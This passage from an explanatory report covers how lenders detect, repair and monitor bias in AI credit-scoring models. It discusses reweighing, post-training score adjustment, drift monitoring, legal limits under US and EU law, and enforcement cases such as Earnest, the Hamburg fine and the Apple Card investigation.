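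$$w(g,y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

In the earlier example, 10% of group A and 14% of group B default, and clinic payments make no difference within either group. Defaults in group B get a weight of 0.77 and those in group A get 1.08, so both groups appear to default at the overall rate of 10.8%. Clinic payments then no longer predict default, so using them would not improve the model's fit to the weighted data. But the model now understates group B's risk, which is really 14%.

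*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) tested this and two other methods on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. The protected group was defined by a rough estimate of applicants' ethnic and social background, based on their surnames and postcodes.

| Model | Ratio before | Ratio after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
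| Logistic regression with reweighing | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.734 | 0.723 |
| Boosted trees, trained so that another model can't infer the group from their internal calculations | not stated | 0.84 | above 0.78 | 0.765 |
| Neural network, with borderline decisions changed afterwards | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.792 | not stated |

The study illustrates the methods, but its figures are inconsistent, so they are poor evidence that the lender could have narrowed the gap with little loss of accuracy. Alcarva reports that the original logistic regression approved the disadvantaged group 5.7 percentage points less often. With a ratio of 0.67 between the two groups' approval rates, that implies rates of about 17% and 12%. About 85% of borrowers in the data repaid, so a model that approved so few people could have been right at most a third of the time, but the paper reports 78.5% accuracy. It also reports a coefficient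 for group membership while stating that group membership was not an input.

A lender can also train many ordinary models with different settings and compare them. One of Hurlin and colleagues' two decision trees passed a fairness test that the other failed, which suggests that this can work. The lender should decide in advance how much accuracy it will give up, and confirm the chosen model's results on new data. If it trained 100 models that all had the same true approval gap, and tested each on its own sample of 400 applicants per group, the best would by luck alone appear to have a gap about 8 percentage points smaller than the true one.

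### Repairing a finished model

Retraining a large model repeatedly is expensive, and each new version needs new explanations. Franks and Miroshnikov (2025), in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*, describe a way to adjust the finished model instead. They developed it at Discover Financial Services, a US credit-card company. The repaired score is the original score $f(x)$ minus a weighted sum of simple corrections $w_j(x)$:

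$$f_\theta(x) = f(x) - \sum_j \theta_j\,w_j(x)$$

A correction can be a function of one input, for example, or the output of some of the model's decision trees. The software chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\text{prediction error}(\theta) + \omega \times \text{group gap}(\theta)$$

Raising $\omega$ puts more emphasis on reducing the gap. The lender can try a range of values and choose among the resulting models, which run from the most accurate to the most equal. The software needs data on people's group membership to set the weights, but the repaired model doesn't use it to score applicants.

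The repaired model stays explainable because its Shapley values are the sum of the original model's and the correction's. Suppose the invented lender adds back 0.20 for clinic payments, leaving a deduction of 0.05. For the applicant who scored 0.40, clinic payments originally contributed −0.205. The correction contributes 0.20 × (1 − 0.18) = +0.164, so the new contribution is −0.041. The applicant now scores 0.60 and gets the loan. A lender that has stored the explanations of the original model and of each correction can explain any model in the series by adding them up.

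Developers often don't know the final cut-off, so Franks and Miroshnikov average the approval gap over all possible cut-offs. For the invented lender, halving the deduction for clinic payments lowers this average from 0.12 to 0.07, even though the actual decisions stay the same. The average should therefore give more weight to the cut-offs that the lender is likely to use, which their method allows.

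No version of the repairs did best on all three public datasets, which covered incomes, bank marketing and reoffending. Only 2,261 of the 41,188 customers in the marketing data belonged to the protected group. On that data, the version with the most adjustable weights did worst because it fitted chance patterns in the training data. It improved a lot when its weights were set to keep its predictions close to the original model's instead of fitting the recorded outcomes again. None of the tests involved loan approvals, so a lender would have to measure how the repairs affect the model's performance on its own applicants.

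### When a repair uses protected attributes

Some repairs would be unlawful. Suppose the invented lender's groups were men and women, and the lender lowered the cut-off to 0.45 for women only. Women's approval rate would rise from 60% to 75%, and the ratio of their rate to men's would rise to 0.90. But a woman who scored 0.45 would get a loan and a man with an identical file would not. That is disparate treatment under ECOA, even though the lender meant to reduce a disparity. Methods that change borderline decisions according to the applicant's group have the same problem.

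The law is less settled when the lender uses group data only to train or adjust a model that gives identical files the same result. Reweighing and the repair by Franks and Miroshnikov both work this way. A lender can argue that an applicant's group doesn't affect the decision. A critic can reply that the lender chose the weights to help one group, and the CFPB's 2026 commentary covers criteria designed to advantage or disadvantage people. The CFPB has also removed a usual defence of such repairs, that the lender needed them to avoid disparate-impact claims under ECOA. The Fair Housing Act and some state laws still give lenders a reason to look for less discriminatory models.

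The safest repairs are those that the lender can justify without mentioning groups. For example, the lender can drop clinic payments because the law restricts medical information and the lender has no evidence that these payments predict default. Using group data only to test the result is safer than using it to set the weights, though the CFPB has declined to give lenders explicit assurance even about testing.

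In the EU, the AI Act's exception for detecting bias doesn't by itself allow a lender to use sensitive data to decide individual applications.

### What the board, the validator and the supervisor need

A chart of Shapley values won't help the board decide whether to accept a risk or pay to remove it. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 finance professionals, mostly in Europe. One had shown such charts to a bank's business team, who couldn't follow them because they were used to regression coefficients. The interviewee ended up describing in plain language how each input affected the score.

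The invented lender's board could read this:

Our model refuses a quarter of applicants with a disability, and about 5% of other applicants, only because they pay a clinic or pharmacy. Removing these payments from the model's inputs would increase the number of loans by 11%, but we don't yet know how many of the new borrowers would default. We recommend removing them now because US law restricts the use of medical information.

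The report should also give the margin of error and name the person responsible for the fix.

The validator needs enough material to reproduce those figures, including the model, the decision log, the explanation settings, the group labels with their error rates, and every alternative the developers tried. Alcarva recommends the "three lines of defence" that banks use for other risks: developers test the model, independent validators and compliance staff challenge the tests, and internal auditors check that both groups have done their jobs. This arrangement works only if the validators can delay a launch.

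The lender should give the supervisor the same figures it gives the board, along with the method and its limits. If the two reports differ, the lender will have to explain why. Some laws and supervisors may require a lender to report a violation without being asked, so the lender should get legal advice as soon as it finds a violation.

### Monitoring after a fix

A model's treatment of different groups can change even if nobody modifies the model. If a recession reduced the share of people with a good income by 18 percentage points in both of the invented lender's groups, the approval-rate ratio under the original formula would fall from 0.72 to 0.66.

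Explanations can change too. An applicant with a low income, a late payment and no clinic payments scores 0.50, and the lender refuses the loan. Before the recession, 58% of applicants have a good income. Afterwards, 40% do:

| Reference population | Income | Payment record | Leading reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants before the recession | −0.116 | −0.105 | Low income |
| Applicants during the recession | −0.080 | −0.105 | Late payment |

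The applicant's file, the model and the score are the same in both rows. Lenders often look for such changes with the population stability index, which compares the share of people in each category before ($q_i$) and after ($p_i$):

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The index for income is 0.13, below the common warning threshold of 0.25, so this check would not trigger a warning even though the leading reason has changed.

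John (2025), in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, used loan data for 2015 to 2024 that included a simulated recession, training a new model each year on all the earlier years and testing it on the next. The AUC stayed between 0.63 and 0.66, but the gap between racial groups moved between 1 and 3 percentage points. The gap varied most during the recession, when income and employment became more influential. A lender that monitored only the AUC would have missed both changes.

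John then compared several ways of updating the explanations. Replacing the fixed reference population with a moving sample of recent applicants gave the most consistent rankings of inputs from year to year. But consistent rankings may not be faithful to the model, since they should change if it starts to rely on different inputs. A lender should therefore calculate the rankings with both a fixed and a recent reference population. If only the recent version changes, the applicants have probably changed rather than the model. Refusal notices should follow one documented rule for choosing the reference period.

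The study's fairness results are less useful. At the cut-off John used, the models identified almost none of the people who defaulted, so a lender using it would have approved nearly everyone, leaving little room for large gaps between groups. John also narrowed the racial gap by using different cut-offs for different groups, which a US lender could not lawfully do.

Small samples make monthly monitoring noisy. If the invented lender removed clinic payments and received 200 applications a month, about 40 would come from people with a disability. The monthly ratio would usually fall between 0.84 and 1.11, although the true ratio is 0.97. The lender should combine several months of data before concluding that the repair has failed.

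The lender should also track whether the people it newly approves repay their loans. Borrowers with clinic payments would rise from 9% to 18% of the loan book, and they would no longer all have a good income and a clean record. If the law allows the lender to keep the payment data for testing, it could find out within a few years whether the deduction was ever justified.

### What enforcement turned on

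In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, one of Earnest's models used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college to score the applicant. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Earnest denied the allegations and admitted nothing, and no court ruled on them. Earnest had stopped using the input in September 2017, almost eight years before the settlement.

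Much of the rest of the case concerned missing controls. The state alleged that Earnest

- never tested its models for disparate impact,
- let loan staff overrule the model without written rules or records,
- automatically refused non-citizens without a green card until June 2023, and
- gave some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusal.

Staff gave wrong reasons for refusals because they chose them from a drop-down menu that lacked some of the educational inputs the model scored. When the software failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work one out without being able to see why the model had refused the application. An auditor who compared the menu with the model's list of inputs would have quickly found the missing options. An explanation of the score would not have revealed the green-card rule, because Earnest applied that rule before the full application.

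The document gives no approval rates, so other lenders can't use the case to work out how large a gap leads to an investigation. Part of the state's argument relied on disparate impact under ECOA, which the CFPB has since rejected. The claims about inaccurate notices don't depend on disparate impact.

The settlement's terms are a guide to what a state regulator expects. Earnest must test its models every year and after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must keep records of each decision for four years, be able to validate every reason on every notice, and stop using the college default rate and school rankings.

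Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for poor explanations, without any finding of bias. The company's software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) reports that the company failed to give those customers adequate information when they asked why. The authority reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and improved its process. Berlin's authority had fined a bank €300,000 in May 2023 over a similar refusal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Fine Against Bank for Lack of Transparency About Automated Decision*.

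In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Goldman Sachs, which issued the Apple Card, had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's. The New York State Department of Financial Services analysed applications from nearly 400,000 New Yorkers and found no unlawful discrimination. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) notes that the bank had a programme for preventing discrimination and could identify the factors behind every decision that people had complained to the department about. These factors included credit scores, debts and missed payments.

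The regulator found that men and women with *equivalent credit characteristics* had similar outcomes. But as with the invented lender, a comparison that holds the model's inputs constant can't show whether one of those inputs is a proxy. The published report doesn't list the characteristics in the regression, so readers can't judge how much this matters.

### Do audits protect the firm?

These cases are consistent with audits helping, but they don't prove that audits prevent fines. Earnest's lack of testing was one of the allegations against it, the Hamburg company's improvements reduced its fine, and Goldman Sachs could answer the regulator's questions. However, the authorities enforced different laws, and a lender that tests its models may also be more careful in other ways. A convincing study would compare similar lenders with and without audits, including lenders that no regulator investigated.

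The Apple Card is better evidence that a sound model doesn't prevent reputational damage. The bank could explain its decisions to the regulator, but its customer service staff couldn't explain them to customers, who also had to wait six months before asking for a higher limit. US law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit but not for setting a low limit, so the bank could comply with the law and still seem to be hiding something. An audit that included a few calls to customer service might have shown before the launch that staff couldn't explain the decisions.

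A firm whose credit model passes review can still be penalised for other failings. CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA* records a later $45 million penalty and $19.8 million in redress over the same card, for misleading customers about interest-free instalments and refunds.

Audit records can also hurt a firm. If the invented lender's auditor reports the ratio of 0.72 and the lender does nothing for two years, the report is evidence that the lender knew about it. In the Earnest case, the state cited internal chats in which staff worried about misapplied adjustments. A written policy that a firm doesn't follow can be worse than no written policy. The state also cited a policy requiring written certification that each new lending criterion complied with fair-lending rules, because the compliance officer had never received such a certification.

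Not testing, which some lenders conclude is safer, is a poor strategy where a firm can be liable for what it *should* have known. Massachusetts framed its claims against Earnest this way. A regulator can also calculate the ratio from the applications and decisions the lender still has.

A lender may be unable to keep all of its audit findings confidential. US law has long let lenders withhold the results of some self-tests from regulators and opposing lawyers, but only if they act on any likely violation. This protection generally covers tests that create new information, such as sending in people who pose as borrowers, and not statistical analysis of existing loan files, so it wouldn't cover most of an explanation audit. A lender should ask a lawyer to check the current rules before the audit starts, because involving one afterwards won't make existing records confidential.

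The lender's best protection is to follow up on every finding. Each one should have an owner, a deadline and a recorded decision, including the reasons if the lender decides to change nothing. Auditors should report what they measured and avoid legal conclusions such as "the model discriminates", which they are usually not qualified to draw.

### What regulators could do with explanations

Regulators can use explanations without understanding a whole model. They can ask for the reasons behind particular decisions that drew complaints, as New York did, or check a sample of refusal notices as an auditor would. They could also run the payee test for medical information on every lender's model, using the same files. This would cost little and make the results comparable across lenders.

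Consumer groups want closer oversight. Consumer Reports asks for regulators with the technical skill to supervise AI in finance, and for an independent standard that puts consumers first. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked for views on AI in 2026. Better Markets (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for more transparency and accountability in financial markets, and NCLC (2026) were among those who replied in August. NCLC's comments cover explainability standards for lending decisions.

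Mandatory independent audits would go further than any of the checks above. Their main advantage is that someone other than the lender or its supplier would choose the explanation settings. But an auditor whom the lender chooses, pays and can replace has a reason to be lenient, so a regulator might assign auditors or recheck a sample of their work.

Cost is the most serious objection. Much of it is fixed, because the auditor has to obtain the data, rebuild the decisions and test the explanations however many loans the lender makes. If an audit cost $200,000, it would add $2 per application for a lender with 100,000 applications a year and $200 for one with 1,000. Computing can add to the cost. An interviewee in a study by Evite and colleagues said that searching for counterfactual explanations was very expensive for a large model.

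These costs are a better reason to adjust the requirement than to drop it. Small lenders often buy their scores from the same few vendors, so one audit of a vendor's model could serve hundreds of them. Each lender would then need to check only its own cut-offs, overrides and notices. Regulators could reserve full audits for large lenders and for those whose approval rates or complaints look unusual.
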